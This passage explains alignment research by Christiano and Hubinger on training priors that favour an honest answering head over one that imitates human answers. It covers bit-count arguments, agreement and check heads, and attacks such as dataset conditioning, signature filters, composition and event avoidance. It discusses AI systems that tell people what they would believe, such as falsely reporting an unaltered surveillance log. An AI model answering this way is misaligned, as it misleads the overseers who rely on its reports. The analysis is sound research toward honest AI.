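Christiano supposes that the first stage specifies half of the world model and both heads, which takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. Without the agreement condition, the second stage would take another N/2, for a total of N + 11,000, which is more than either model alone. If the agreement condition saves 10,000 bits, the second stage takes N/2 − 10,000, and the total falls to N + 1,000.

| System | World model | Heads | Saved by agreement | Total |
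|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model alone | N | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Imitating model alone | N | 1,000 | 0 | N + 1,000 |
| Both heads together | N | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |

The whole argument depends on the 10,000 bits in the last row, which Christiano gets by comparing two ways of arriving at correct language use by chance. One is to draw an honest head at random, which succeeds with probability 2^(−10,000) by the definition of its length. The other is to draw a human model at random and get one that describes a person who uses language correctly. He assumes this is equally likely.

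If random human models use language correctly more often than that, the saving shrinks. With a probability of 2^(−6,000), for example, agreement would save 6,000 bits and the total would be N + 5,000, which is 4,000 bits more than the imitating model needs. Christiano mentions an extreme case in which the world model simulates physics from the Big Bang until creatures with language evolve. Correct language use might be quite common among the people in random world models of this kind. He thinks such cases are harmless in combination with iterated amplification, a method in which people answer hard questions with the help of AI systems, but he does not argue for this.

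Hubinger's version of the calculation makes the assumption easier to judge. The saving is approximately the description length of the simplest human model that makes the heads agree. (This treats the simplest such model as the only one that counts. Christiano conjectures that the error is at most a constant factor, but he has no proof.) The two-headed system therefore draws level if

L(simplest human model that makes the heads agree) ≈ L(honest head)

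Both sides have to encode what words mean, so the lengths could well be similar. It's harder to see why they should differ by only a few hundred bits.

The training questions must also be numerous and varied. A human model that guesses the answers to n yes-or-no questions gets them all right with probability 2^(−n), so n such questions can save roughly n bits at most. Christiano's example needs at least 10,000 questions, and they have to cover most of the language, because questions about trains reveal little about how people use words about medicine.

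#### A dispute over 1,000 bits

Alex Amadori objected in a comment that agreement should save only 9,000 bits. He reasoned that if the honest head takes 10,000 bits and the imitating head takes 1,000, the 9,000-bit difference reflects how rare truthful humans are in the world model. The total would then be N + 2,000, and the imitating model would still win.

Christiano replied that the length of a head does not measure how often something occurs in the world model. A fraction 2^(−10,000) of all possible functions answer questions correctly. A fraction 2^(−1,000) look up what a human says, but this does not affect whether the human is right. His reply answers Amadori's derivation, but the figure of 10,000 is an assumption about random human models, and nobody has measured it. If the true figure were 10% lower, the imitating model would regain its lead.

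#### Why a tie is the best result

Christiano doesn't expect the method ever to favour honesty. The second stage can also make the heads agree by rewriting the imitating head as a copy of the honest one, and this is always possible. The copy takes about 10,000 bits to write out, so a random second-stage draw produces it with probability about 2^(−10,000). The heads therefore agree at least that often, and the saving cannot exceed 10,000 bits.

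Forbidding the second stage to change the heads probably wouldn't help, because training could build the honest translation into the world model instead. The limit could be much lower if the second stage could reuse the existing honest head without writing it out again. Making the heads agree would then take few bits, so the agreement condition would save few.

### The general form

In 2022 Adam Scherlis restated the idea without any reference to language or human models. Suppose a random process draws a pair (a, b) with probability p(a, b), and G is some condition on the pair. Draw a first. Then draw b repeatedly, keeping a fixed, until G holds. Pairs that violate G end up with probability zero, and every other pair has the probability

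p_G(a, b) = p(a, b) / p(G | a)

where p(G | a) is the chance that G holds for a random b, given a. The fussier a is about its partner, the smaller this chance and the larger the boost for the partners that fit.

For example, suppose the pair we want has probability 1 in 100,000 and the unwanted pair 1 in 10,000. For the wanted a, one b in ten satisfies G. For the unwanted a, every b does. Then

wanted: (1/100,000) / (1/10) = 1/10,000

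unwanted: (1/10,000) / 1 = 1/10,000

Before the redrawing, the wanted pair was a tenth as probable as the other, and now the two are equally probable. The wanted pair would end up twice as probable as the other if only one b in twenty satisfied G, and half as probable if one in five did.

Suppose 1,000 out of a million draws produce the wanted a. At the first attempt, 10 of these also have the wanted b, another 90 satisfy G with some other b, and 900 fail. Redrawing b for the 900 until they pass raises the number with the wanted b from 10 to 100. The unwanted pair came up 100 times at the first attempt and stays at 100, because G always holds for it. Redrawing only moves probability between pairs that share the same a, so the wanted pair can never become more probable than its a.

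In Christiano's application, a contains the heads and b contains the human model. The wanted a has one honest head and one imitating head. The unwanted a has two imitating heads, which are hardly more complex than one because the second is a copy. The wanted pair starts out 2^10,000 times less probable than the unwanted pair, and p(G | a) is 2^(−10,000) for the wanted pair and 1 for the unwanted pair, so the two pairs tie again.

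Scherlis also suggests using the formula to find the second-simplest solution to a problem. For example, the simplest way for an image classifier to recognise dogs might be by the grass behind them. Two copies of that solution always agree, so they gain nothing from the redrawing. Two different solutions agree only if the rest of the network is right, so they gain a lot. He proposes trying this on ordinary image recognition. It would produce both solutions but not show which was which.

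He also warns that the formula compares only the two pairs we have thought of. A third pair may gain more than either, for instance if its *a* imposes a condition that exploits regularities in the training data.

### Breaking the tie with more careful labels

Even if the count is what Christiano hopes, the developers have a system whose two heads agree on every training question, but no reason to prefer it to one that only imitates. They also don't know which head's answers to use. In the next part of his proposal, Christiano tries to solve both problems by producing labels in two ways.

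In the quick process (Christiano calls it "simple"), somebody who is present answers the question. In the careful process (his "complex"), investigators collect camera footage, computer records and answers from many people, and work out the answer as well as they can, with help from AI systems if necessary. They can also label imagined cases, such as one in which a blackmailer fools the person who answers.

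The developers then assemble two datasets. The small one contains only questions on which they believe the quick process is right, and they use it for the agreement condition. The large one contains the small one plus some cases where the quick process makes a mistake that the careful process catches. Christiano suggests these extra cases might number a tenth of the small dataset. The main head, whose answers people will use, has to predict the labels in the large dataset.

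A head that imitates the quick process now fails as the main head because it gets the added cases wrong. A head that imitates the careful process still passes, as it would with careful labels alone. Christiano answers that the careful process should take more bits to imitate, say 2,000 instead of 1,000, while the agreement requirement offsets the bits needed to specify the honest head. Each head could be honest, imitate the quick process or imitate the careful one, which gives nine combinations. The three with a quick imitator as the main head don't fit the labels, and the other six compare as follows.

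| Main head | Other head | Bits for both heads | Saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Quick imitator | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Honest | Careful imitator | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Careful imitator | Careful imitator | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| Careful imitator | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Careful imitator | Quick imitator | At least 2,000 | Less than 1,000 | More than N + 1,000 |

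The combination in the top row wins, and its main head is honest. If the numbers are right, it beats the pair of careful imitators by 1,000 bits, a factor of 2^1,000.

Christiano calls the assumptions behind this "somewhat-heroic", which seems fair. The most delicate assumption is again the size of the saving. The winning combination takes N + 11,000 bits minus whatever agreement saves, and two careful imitators take N + 2,000, so agreement has to save more than 9,000 bits. At Amadori's figure of exactly 9,000, honesty and careful imitation would tie.

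The last row also assumes that a careful imitator and a quick imitator agree on the small dataset fairly often by chance. Otherwise, requiring them to agree would make that combination take little information to specify too. Christiano finds this assumption plausible because the careful process will usually reach the same answer as the person who was there. Knowing which answers count as errors requires some information about people, but much less than knowing a language does.

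It is also unclear whether careful labels are harder to imitate. Christiano's best reason for thinking they are is that the investigators get help from AI systems. A system cannot easily simulate another as large as itself, so it would have to predict the outcome indirectly, perhaps by working out how several copies of itself would behave in a game. But he worries that the quick imitator might need equally complicated shortcuts to run at a reasonable speed, in which case the difference could vanish.

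#### Mistakes that even careful labellers make

The honest head's 1,000-bit lead also depends on it fitting the large dataset as well as the careful imitator does. Suppose the careful labellers make occasional mistakes that the imitator predicts with certainty, while the honest head gives each mistaken label a probability of only 1 in 1,024. Each mistake then reduces the lead by 10 bits, so 100 mistakes erase it and any more put the imitator ahead. In a dataset of a million labels, 100 mistakes is an error rate of one in 10,000.

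Christiano accepts that perfect labels are impossible and hopes that labels will suffice if they contain no mistake the system can identify. For example, people counting the chairs in a room might miss one hidden behind something. If the system doesn't know about that chair either, its honest answer matches the label and the error does no harm. The error is harmful only if the system knows about the chair and understands why people missed it.

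Such a system could in principle point out the mistake. Christiano suggests asking it to explain how the labellers went wrong, so that people only have to recognise the explanation as plausible. He acknowledges that a system might learn to invent such explanations, but expects the earlier steps to keep training from favouring one that did. This makes the labels depend on the bit count, which already depends on the labels.

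### Where the bits go

The two-stage argument assumes that the first stage contains the heads and a world model without its human model, and that the second stage adds the human model. Agreement saves no bits on any part of the human model that the first stage has already fixed. If the first stage contained half of the information about how people use words, for instance, agreement would save perhaps 5,000 bits instead of 10,000, and the total would be N + 6,000.

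The prior may add a penalty for putting the human model in one group of parameters and everything else in the other. Hubinger calls this the *bit-splitting problem*. His derivation sets the penalty to zero, which he describes as "quite suspect".

Whether there is a penalty depends on how the prior measures size. For real neural networks, Christiano models size as the squared distance of the parameters from their starting values. If a parameter has to move by 1 in total, making the whole move in one stage gives a penalty of 1² = 1, but moving by a half in each of the two stages gives (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2. This prior therefore spreads every change evenly over both stages, including changes that belong to the human model. If the penalty is the plain distance instead of its square, the total is 1 either way, and the system can put its information wherever it is most useful. Christiano concedes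 in a comment that his intuitive argument needs something closer to the plain distance.

Neither formula realistically describes how neural networks learn, so Hubinger thinks bit-splitting might not be a problem. If it is, he suggests an architecture in which both groups of parameters can grow as large as they need to, with a penalty proportional to their size. Today's networks usually have a fixed size during training, but he thinks this would not be very hard to change.

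Training such a system raises a further difficulty. The quantity to maximise is, in outline,

fit to the labels − cost of stage 1 − cost of stage 2 − penalty for disagreement + bits saved by agreement

The first four terms are easy to compute. To compute the last one, the developers would have to estimate what fraction of all possible second stages make the heads agree, and do so again every time the first stage changed. Christiano hopes to avoid this by updating the two stages alternately, as in a generative adversarial network, where two networks train against each other and each adapts gradually to the other's changes. This version penalises disagreement without forbidding it, so training could also reduce the penalty by making the modelled world simpler than the real one.

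### Questions with many honest answers

So far every question has had one right answer, as "Will Alice take the train home?" does. But "What is happening with Alice?" has many true answers. She is at work, she has a cold, and someone is about to blackmail her. An honest answer has to select from these facts and put them into words.

A reader of Hubinger's post argued that this undermines the agreement condition. To match a human's answer to an open question, the honest head has to translate the world model and also choose the same truths the human would choose. To do that reliably, it would need something very close to a prediction of the human, and then it is hard to say how it differs from the imitating head. If the honest head makes its own choice instead, the two heads disagree even when the human model is perfect, and the procedure rejects that model.

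Differences in wording alone can keep the honest head from matching the human's answers, as a comment on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out. If each answer has eight equally good phrasings and the honest head picks one at random, its probability of matching the human's phrasing on all of 100 questions is 8^(−100), or 2^(−300).

Christiano replied that training should not reward exact imitation. People would compare two answers and say only whether one is unambiguously worse, and training would penalise the system only for clearly worse answers. "Alice is at work" and "Alice has a cold" would both be acceptable, while "Alice is on holiday" would not. He would loosen the agreement condition in the same way, so that the honest head only has to give answers that the imitating head would rate as plausible.

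This allows for differences in wording and harmless differences in emphasis, but agreement then saves fewer bits per question. Suppose one random answer in 1,000 passes an exact match, so that agreement saves about 10 bits, and one in ten passes the looser standard, so that it saves about 3.3. The developers would then need about 3,000 questions instead of 1,000 to save 10,000 bits, which is probably manageable. A human model that finds every answer plausible is a worse problem. It takes few bits to describe and always passes the looser test, so agreement would save very little, however many questions there were. The developers would have to include answers that the human model must reject, just as a consistency test needs items that call for a "no".

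Omissions are harder still, because "Alice is at work" is true, and a labeller who doesn't know about the blackmail will not think it clearly worse than an answer that mentions it. Christiano would handle such cases by asking narrower questions. Once people can find out what the system believes about closed questions, such as whether anyone is threatening Alice, two AI systems could debate which answer to the open question is best, and people could use the honest head to check the factual claims they make.

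The reader was not convinced, because somebody still has to judge which answer is best, and a system trained to judge could learn to predict human judgements instead of judging honestly. Hubinger is more optimistic. He would train only on closed questions with clear answers and trust the honest head to generalize to open ones, though he admits the hard part is becoming confident that training produced an honest head.

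Closed questions may be enough for many safety purposes. Christiano is concerned with plain cases, such as a system that reports that nobody entered a data centre when an intruder got in and altered the surveillance logs, and he doesn't claim to have a general definition of an honest answer. Even for the plain cases, he did not think the proposal worked as it stood. In *A naive alignment strategy*, his next post, he wrote of his attempt to fix the bias towards imitation, "I don't think I succeeded", though he was still fairly optimistic that some other approach would. He was less sure about the reply to the open-question objection, which he said still had many problems that might or might not be soluble.

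## Moving the agreement test from a dataset to all inputs

Christiano's bit count compares the honest model with the imitating one, but a prior ranks every possible system, including some he had not thought of. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger looks for such systems by playing both sides of a game. A defender proposes a prior and describes an honest system that should do well under it. An attacker then looks for a different system that fits the training data equally well but is more probable under the same prior. The attacker may make any reasonable assumption, so a successful attack shows only that the defender has no good argument that training would avoid the bad system, not that training would produce it.

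### An answer head and a check head

Hubinger restates the proposal to make the attacks easier to see. The system still has two heads on top of one world model, but only the *answer head* answers questions. The *check head* outputs "true" or "false" for each input and question, and the prior keeps a second-stage draw only if the check head outputs "true" on every training example. In the honest system, the answer head gives the honest answer, and the check head outputs "true" when that answer matches the imitating answer.

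The two versions are equivalent. To turn two ordinary heads into an answer head and a check head, one uses the first head for the answers and builds a check head that outputs whether the two original heads agree. To go back, one builds a second head that gives the same answer as the answer head when the check is true and a different answer when it is false.

Agreement between honest and imitating answers is therefore only one of the conditions that a check head can impose. The first stage can impose any condition on what the second stage fills in, and the prior penalizes only the statement of that condition. Similarly, "the number that reaches Alice" identifies a telephone number without containing its digits. Someone still has to look up the digits, and the redrawing does the equivalent by finding values that meet the condition, which adds no penalty under this prior.

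As one reader of Hubinger's post pointed out, the first stage is drawn at random, so its condition is random too, rather than chosen by anything in the system. But a first stage is more probable if its condition saves more bits than it uses, and training searches for the most probable system.

In Christiano's example, the world model takes N bits (about a trillion), the honest head 10,000 and the imitating head 1,000. Suppose an imitating model also has a check head whose condition takes c bits to state, and that a fraction 2^(−s) of second-stage draws meet this condition. The total is then

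N + 1,000 + c − s

The simplest check head always outputs "true", which makes c and s both roughly zero. The same reader asked what would stop training from settling on this head, since it is simpler than any real check. Nothing would stop it. Hubinger replied that the resulting system is the ordinary imitating model, which gets no reduction in bits in the second stage. The honest system matches the imitating model's N + 1,000 bits if agreement saves the full 10,000. The imitating model needs fewer bits than the honest system if it can use some other condition for which s is larger than c.

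### Getting the world model from the data

The condition that Hubinger considers probably the most fatal to the original proposal concerns the training inputs. In the Alice example, each input is a video of the last few days. Suppose the check head splits every video into two parts and reports "true" only if the world model can predict the second part from the first with certainty. This condition takes few bits to state, but hardly any random world model can meet it, because that requires correctly predicting how trains run, how people move around a flat and what Alice usually does on a Tuesday.

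A condition can save bits only on parts that the second stage draws. Hubinger's honest system leaves only the human model to the second stage, but the attacker leaves the whole world model to it. That stage then redraws the world model until it predicts the training videos, so most of the imitating model's world model takes no bits to specify.

Certainty is hard to achieve with real footage, and Hubinger assumes that each input has a suitable split. A looser threshold would probably work almost as well for the attacker. The condition can save at most as many bits as the predicted parts contain, but fifty hours of video at a typical five megabits per second take up 900 billion bits.

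An honest model can respond by adopting the same condition in addition to agreement. Let t be the number of bits that agreement saves *on top of* what the other condition has already saved. The honest model's total is

N + 11,000 + c − s − t

which is 10,000 − t bits more than the imitating model needs. The two tie only if t is still 10,000.

Suppose the condition takes 2,000 bits to state and determines nine tenths of the world model, including everything about how people use language.

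| Answers | Condition in the check head | Heads | Stating the extra condition | Saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating | None | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | N + 1,000 |
| Honest | Agreement | 11,000 | 0 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Imitating | Predictable videos | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.9N | 0.1N + 3,000 |
| Honest | Predictable videos and agreement | 11,000 | 2,000 | 0.9N | 0.1N + 13,000 |

The new condition reduces the honest model's deficit from about 900 billion bits to 10,000. A world model that predicts the videos must also predict the people in them and what they say, so it already describes people who use words correctly. Nearly every draw that meets the first condition therefore also makes the honest and imitating answers agree, and t falls to about zero. Removing the agreement condition and the imitating head from the honest model would still leave it 9,000 bits behind, which is the gap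 Christiano set out to close.

Hubinger calls this the *dataset conditioning* problem. A prior is supposed to describe what is probable before we see the data, but a check on the training examples adds information about those examples to the prior. Christiano's plan to require agreement only on a smaller and cleaner dataset would not prevent this, because the questions in that dataset also come with real videos.

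### Checking every possible input

The repair is to require the check head to report "true" for every possible input and question, so the condition no longer depends on which inputs the developers collected. Training uses the dataset only afterwards, to find the systems that fit it. Hubinger calls this the "dataset-less" proposal.

When the test covers all inputs, no second-stage draw can meet the requirement that videos be predictable. The inputs include every possible sequence of frames, so the same first half can continue with Alice boarding her train or with Alice vanishing from the platform. No world model can predict both with certainty.

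Plain agreement would fail too, because the possible questions include many that people get wrong. A reader of the post asked whether a system whose heads agreed on everything would have to say "I don't know" when asked to translate a German phrase, because the human it models knows no German. In the original version, the developers avoid such cases by selecting questions that people answer correctly. Nobody selects the questions in the new version, so the check head also needs an understandability check, which removes the agreement requirement when a human couldn't be expected to understand the question and answer it correctly. Hubinger's defender assumes that this check adds few bits, which he calls somewhat sketchy.

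As a side benefit of the dataset-free check, developers no longer have to collect thousands of reliable questions to offset the complexity of the honest head, because the condition covers every question a human would understand.

There are too many possible inputs to check one by one. Even for black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, there are 2^10,000 possibilities, or about 10^3,010. Hubinger suggests training a second network, the *adversary*, to search for inputs and questions for which the check head outputs "false", while the main system learns to eliminate such cases. He compares this to a generative adversarial network, as Christiano did with the training of his two stages.

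Hubinger expects such a search to be difficult but hopes it is feasible. The search would only approximate the dataset-free check, because it would miss any inputs the adversary cannot find.

### A filter for real inputs

An imitating model could still get its world model as a by-product if its check head could tell real inputs from invented ones. The condition would then be that each input is either invented or has a second part that the world model can predict from the first. Invented videos would pass automatically, so the condition would constrain only real ones.

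In the original version, the prior supplied the real inputs, but now the system needs its own filter to recognise them. Hubinger thinks this filter could plausibly add about as much to the system as the attack would remove. The filter has to accept a video in which Alice takes an umbrella because it rained that morning, and reject an equally lifelike video of a morning that never happened. Knowing which videos occur in the world requires predicting the world, so the filter might need a complete copy of the world model. In that case c and s are both about N, and the attacker gains nothing.

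The filter can't avoid this problem by using the world model from the second stage. If that world model determined which inputs were real, a world model under which no input was real would pass automatically. The condition would then rule out few draws and save few bits.

A crude filter would not work either. Suppose the developers recorded all their videos with one camera, whose serial number appears at the start of each file. A filter that checks for this number takes very few bits, but the possible inputs include nonsense videos that also start with it. Their second halves are unpredictable, so no world model could meet the condition. Such a short filter can help the attacker only if the adversary cannot produce fakes that pass it.

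### A filter for signed documents

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner of the private key uses it to sign a document, and anyone with the matching public key can easily verify the signature. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a new signature that passes.

Suppose the training data include a public key and many documents signed with the matching private key. The check head could then require that every input either carries no valid signature for that key or has a second part that the world model can predict from its first. A public key can be as short as 256 bits, and a short program can verify signatures, so this filter takes far fewer bits to specify than one that recognises real inputs in general.

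The attacker's gain depends on what the adversary is able to produce.

| Adversary | Signed documents it can test | What the condition saves |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | All possible ones, including nonsense that nobody ever signed | Nothing |
| Knows the training data but cannot forge signatures | Only the real ones in the data | Possibly a lot |
| Knows neither the data nor the private key | None | Nothing |

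The second case is the dangerous one because that adversary never comes across a signed document that nobody wrote. In practice, the check then covers only real documents, so it is again conditioned on a dataset. If the signers are people writing in ordinary language, a world model that predicts their documents must contain a lot of information about how they use words.

The honest model can add the signature condition to its own check head, but agreement may then save fewer bits. If the signed documents supplied 4,000 of the 10,000 bits that a human model needs to use language correctly, agreement would save only the other 6,000 (t = 6,000), and the honest model would be 4,000 bits behind.

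Hubinger's defence is to keep the dataset away from the adversary. The adversary then can't produce a single signed document, so the condition never rules anything out and saves no bits. But this might make the proposal impossible to carry out, because the adversary still has to find questions that a human would understand but on which the honest and imitating answers differ, without ever having seen a video or read a sentence of English. If it produced only noise, the understandability check would waive the agreement requirement every time, and the honest model would lose its saving as well. Some of the data might also reach the adversary indirectly, because it trains against a system that has learned from that data.

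### Logical consistency and the composition problem

Some useful conditions don't refer to the data, so the repair doesn't prevent them. Hubinger's example is logical consistency. He assumes that the world model produces basic statements about the situation and that a deduction procedure derives further statements from them. The honest head looks for its answer among these statements, while the imitating head looks for a statement about how a human would respond.

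A random world model may well lead to contradictions, for example that Alice is on the train and also at home in bed. An imitating model's check head could report "true" only when the derived statements contain no contradiction. This condition is short, and a model that leaves its whole world model to the second stage then has to specify only what consistency doesn't settle. Testing agreement on all inputs can leave even less to specify, because a world model that is consistent for every possible video is at least as rare as one that is consistent for the training videos.

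The honest model can again require both consistency and agreement. Whether that restores the tie depends on how the two conditions overlap. (Hubinger's pseudocode for this system puts the imitating answer in the answer head, apparently by mistake.)

Suppose one second-stage draw in eight is consistent and one in eight makes the honest and imitating answers agree, so either condition alone saves 3 bits. Suppose also that the honest head takes 3 bits. If the conditions are unrelated, one draw in 64 meets both, which saves 6 bits. Agreement then adds 3 bits to the 3 that consistency saves, enough to offset the honest head. But if half of the consistent draws also produce agreement, one draw in 16 meets both, which saves only 4 bits. Agreement then adds just 1 bit, and the honest model is 2 bits short.

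Hubinger calls this the *composition problem*. It arises because the first stage has to specify the honest head before the consistency condition takes effect. If the consistency condition provides information about language, the rest of the system needs a shorter description, but the honest head still needs its full description. He counts the filters for real inputs and signed documents as composition problems too, since they add to the length of the attacker's description in the same way.

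An overlap can hurt the honest model, but the opposite effect can hardly help it because, as Christiano noted, agreement should never offset more complexity than the honest head adds.

It is hard to say how large the overlap would be. Hubinger describes no mechanism by which a world model would learn what words mean from consistency, and there is some reason to doubt that it would learn much this way, because a world in which everybody calls trains "cheese" contains no contradiction. But even a 1% overlap, or 100 bits, would make the honest model 2^100 times less probable than its competitor.

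A small overlap might be tolerable if the rest of Christiano's plan worked. His more careful labels are supposed to give the honest model an advantage of 1,000 bits, which would easily outweigh a loss of 100 bits. Hubinger leaves that part of the plan aside, and consistency is only one of the conditions an attacker could try.

### More than two rounds

Since the composition problem comes from the order of the two stages, Hubinger suggests adding more stages. The first round could impose consistency. A later round would specify the honest head and impose agreement, and the human model would have to satisfy both conditions. Because the honest head would come later, any information about language that the consistency condition provides could make the head easier to specify too.

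Suppose consistency supplies 1,000 of the 10,000 bits that a random human model needs to use language correctly. With two stages, agreement saves 9,000 bits, but the honest head still needs 10,000. An extra round might reduce the head's requirement to 9,000 bits, which would restore the tie.

But the head's description might shrink by less than that. The head translates logical statements into words, while the human model describes somebody who uses those words, so information that shortens one description may not shorten the other by the same amount. Hubinger isn't convinced that the amounts would match even with the extra rounds, though he would consider it major progress to reduce the composition problem to that question.

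His procedure allows any number of rounds, so in principle it could handle several conditions in turn. He had not fully worked it out, and he warns that parts of it could be extremely difficult to implement in machine learning, because they require suitable later draws to exist. Training would have to score a half-specified system by whether any way of completing it could pass.

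## Deciding which questions a human would understand

The dataset-free check covers every possible input so that no condition can depend on the data the developers collected. Some of those inputs come with questions that people get wrong, such as the one about Alice's blackmailer. If the two heads had to agree on those questions, the prior would rule out the correct human model because that model correctly predicts that people miss the blackmail.

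The understandability check in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* excuses such questions. With it, the full condition for every input and question is

the heads agree, or the human does not understand the question

The check is part of the first stage, so the system has to use bits for it. The check can draw on everything the world model implies, including what it implies about people.

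### "Does understand" and "should understand"

The obvious definition is that a person understands a question if they answer it correctly. The honest head supplies the correct answer and the imitating head supplies the person's answer, so "the human understands the question" comes to mean "the heads agree". The condition then reads

the heads agree, or the heads do not agree

Every human model meets this condition, including one that gets everything wrong. The prior therefore rejects no draws and agreement saves no bits, so the honest model gains no advantage. Similarly, a teacher who marked only the questions each pupil had got right would give everybody full marks.

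Hubinger therefore wants the check to establish whether the human *should* understand the question. If a person in that position ought to answer correctly and the modelled person doesn't, the human model is faulty and the prior should reject it. If nobody in that position could have known the answer, the mistake is not evidence against the human model.

This definition has to be short. With Christiano's figures, the honest model needs N + 11,000 bits for its world model and two heads. If the check takes u bits and agreement saves s, the total is

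N + 11,000 + u − s

The imitating model needs N + 1,000 bits. Since s can't be more than about 10,000, every bit used for the check puts the honest model one bit behind. Christiano's more careful labels might give the honest model a 1,000-bit lead to use for the check, but that lead also has to cover any other shortfall.

Some short definitions don't work. Asking the modelled person whether they are sure of their answer would fail as a check, because people who have been fooled are often quite sure. It would take few bits, since the imitating head already computes what people say. But an observer who has seen no blackmailer will confidently say that there isn't one, and the prior would again reject the correct human model.

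The check also can't exempt every input that never occurred in the real world. That would require a way to distinguish real inputs from the rest, and the dataset-free proposal is safe only if doing so takes roughly as many bits as the world model itself.

A more principled definition could use the idealised human that Christiano describes, for a different purpose, in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. This person reasons perfectly about probabilities from what they have observed, then puts the result into words. Asked whether there is a cat in the room, they might say that there was one until recently but it has probably just left. We could say that a real person should understand a question if the idealised person would answer it correctly from the same observations. This gives sensible results for Alice. The idealised observer has watched her commute and can predict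 the train, but has no evidence of the blackmail, so the check would not require the real observer to understand the question about it.

This definition needs a rule for turning a person's beliefs into words and a description of how that person pictures the world. The check might reuse some of the language from the honest head. But the person's picture of the world is part of the human model, which isn't drawn until the second stage.

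Hubinger has no satisfactory solution to this *understandability checking problem*, but he thinks it is the most likely of the remaining problems to turn out not to be a problem, because intuitively a simple definition should exist. People find it easy to say "you couldn't have known that", but this is only weak evidence that the definition is short, since anyone who makes that judgement already knows a great deal about other people.

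### Rocks for brains

The simplest way to define the check is to use whatever human model the second stage draws. But then the draw affects who counts as able to answer. The second stage can produce a human who understands nothing, and under the check, no questions count as ones that human could understand. Hubinger calls this the *rocks for brains* problem.

Suppose the check counts a person as able to answer if they have seen enough to work out the answer and they attach some meaning to each word in the question. The second stage might draw any of three people. The first is competent. The second thinks "bus" means any large vehicle with rows of seats, including trains. The third understands nothing.

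| Question | Honest answer | Competent human | Partly mistaken human | Empty human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Alice take the train home? | Yes | "Yes": agrees | "Yes": agrees | No answer: excused |
| Will Alice take a bus home? | No | "No": agrees | "Yes": disagrees | No answer: excused |
| Will someone blackmail Alice? | Yes | "No": excused | "No": excused | No answer: excused |
| Result | | Passes | Fails | Passes |

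The check fails the person who misuses one word but passes the person who has no words. The person who misuses a word would also pass if they had never heard the word "bus", because the check would excuse them from the second question. A draw can therefore avoid any difficult part of the language by leaving it out. The empty human is a degenerate solution that takes hardly any bits to specify, like the judge that always says "yes".

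The empty human is a problem because it makes the check easy to pass. With a human model of 20 bits, agreement saved 10 bits when only one draw in 1,024 passed. If one draw in four is an empty human, at least a quarter of all draws pass, so agreement saves no more than 2 bits.

The same thing happens in the full-sized example. The saving is roughly the length of the shortest human model that passes. Christiano's argument depends on that length being about 10,000 bits, but a model of a human who never answers anything might take only 50 bits.

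One could try to protect the check by giving it its own standard of competence, independent of the human model. Hubinger considers this but expects such a check to be quite large, while the argument for the dataset-free proposal rests on the assumption that the check is small. The table illustrates the dilemma with made-up check sizes. In each case the imitating model needs N + 1,000 bits.

| How the check works | Bits for the check | Saved by agreement | Honest model's total |
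|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly and for free | 0 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Consults the human model that was drawn | 300 | 50 | N + 11,250 |
| Has its own standard of competence | 5,000 | 10,000 | N + 6,000 |

In the second row, the honest model would do better without the check and the imitating head, since it needs only N + 10,000 bits on its own.

Hubinger thinks the problem is basically fatal to the dataset-free proposal, just as conditioning on the dataset was to Christiano's original. He describes the choice between them as "pick your poison".

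### Empty only where it does no harm

Training would not produce a system that models people as having empty heads. Alice is one of the people in the world model, and if her head is empty, the system can't predict that she will catch a train, so it would get the training questions wrong. The empty human can still ruin the saving, because the prior redraws before any labels are used.

In a footnote, Hubinger describes a variant that does fit the training answers. The answer head gives honest answers, so it needs the human model only for questions about people, and only in enough detail to get the training questions right. The attacker can therefore build a human model that switches to a realistic human when an input requires knowledge of people and uses the empty one otherwise.

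Suppose the question is whether a river will flood tonight. The answer head computes the answer from the weather and the riverbank, without using the human model. The imitating head has to predict what a person would say, but the human model is empty, so the person it represents doesn't understand the question. The check makes an exception for questions that person doesn't understand, so the condition holds.

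The attacker no longer has to specify anything that people believe about rivers, metals or stars, except where those beliefs matter for predicting other people. This human model is shorter than the correct one if

L(switch) < L(beliefs left out)

Hubinger expects the switch to be short, since it needs to do little more than check whether the honest head uses the human model. If the switch takes 200 bits and the missing beliefs take 3,000, the attacker's version is 2,800 bits shorter. Both versions have the same first stage, so redrawing raises their probabilities by the same factor, and the shorter one ends up 2^2,800 times more probable.

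This variant seems less alarming than an imitating model because it still has an honest answer head, and it may well be right about the flood. Its mistakes concern what people know, and they could appear in questions about people that were unlike anything in training. It also shows that the agreement condition would test very little by then, since the modelled human would need to use words correctly only when the subject is other people.

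### Events that never happen

The attacker can also change how people behave instead of changing the check. Hubinger calls this *event avoidance*. The human model leaves out everything about how people would act in some complicated situation and adds a rule that stops them from ever getting into it.

His example is a person who lives for a million years. It would be very complicated to describe how such a person thinks and talks, but it is simple to add that nobody ever chooses to live that long. If the event never happens in the world model, the heads can't disagree about it. The altered human model wins if

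L(rule that avoids the event) < L(behaviour left out)

If a 100-bit rule lets the altered model leave out 5,000 bits of behaviour, the model would be 4,900 bits shorter. The event must not occur in the training data, because the altered model would get those cases wrong, but that leaves plenty of events to choose from.

A system's errors about people who live for a million years hardly matter, but errors about other rare events are more worrying. Suppose nobody commits blackmail in any of the training videos. A human model in which people never blackmail each other might then be shorter than one that covers how blackmailers choose their victims and how the victims react. If asked whether Alice is being blackmailed, the honest head would answer "no", because it would faithfully report a world model that doesn't include blackmail. Christiano's plan to add imagined cases in which a blackmailer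 fools the observer would rule out this omission, but developers can't imagine every event that a shorter model might leave out.

Any simplicity prior somewhat favours systems that omit what they don't need to fit the data. The agreement condition also favours omission, because the heads can differ in fewer situations if the world contains fewer. Hubinger thinks the attack probably works against Christiano's original proposal too, but is significantly more pronounced in the dataset-free version. This is presumably because agreement on all inputs covers far more situations than any training set does, so an attacker gains more by removing situations.

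#### Holding the honest answer still

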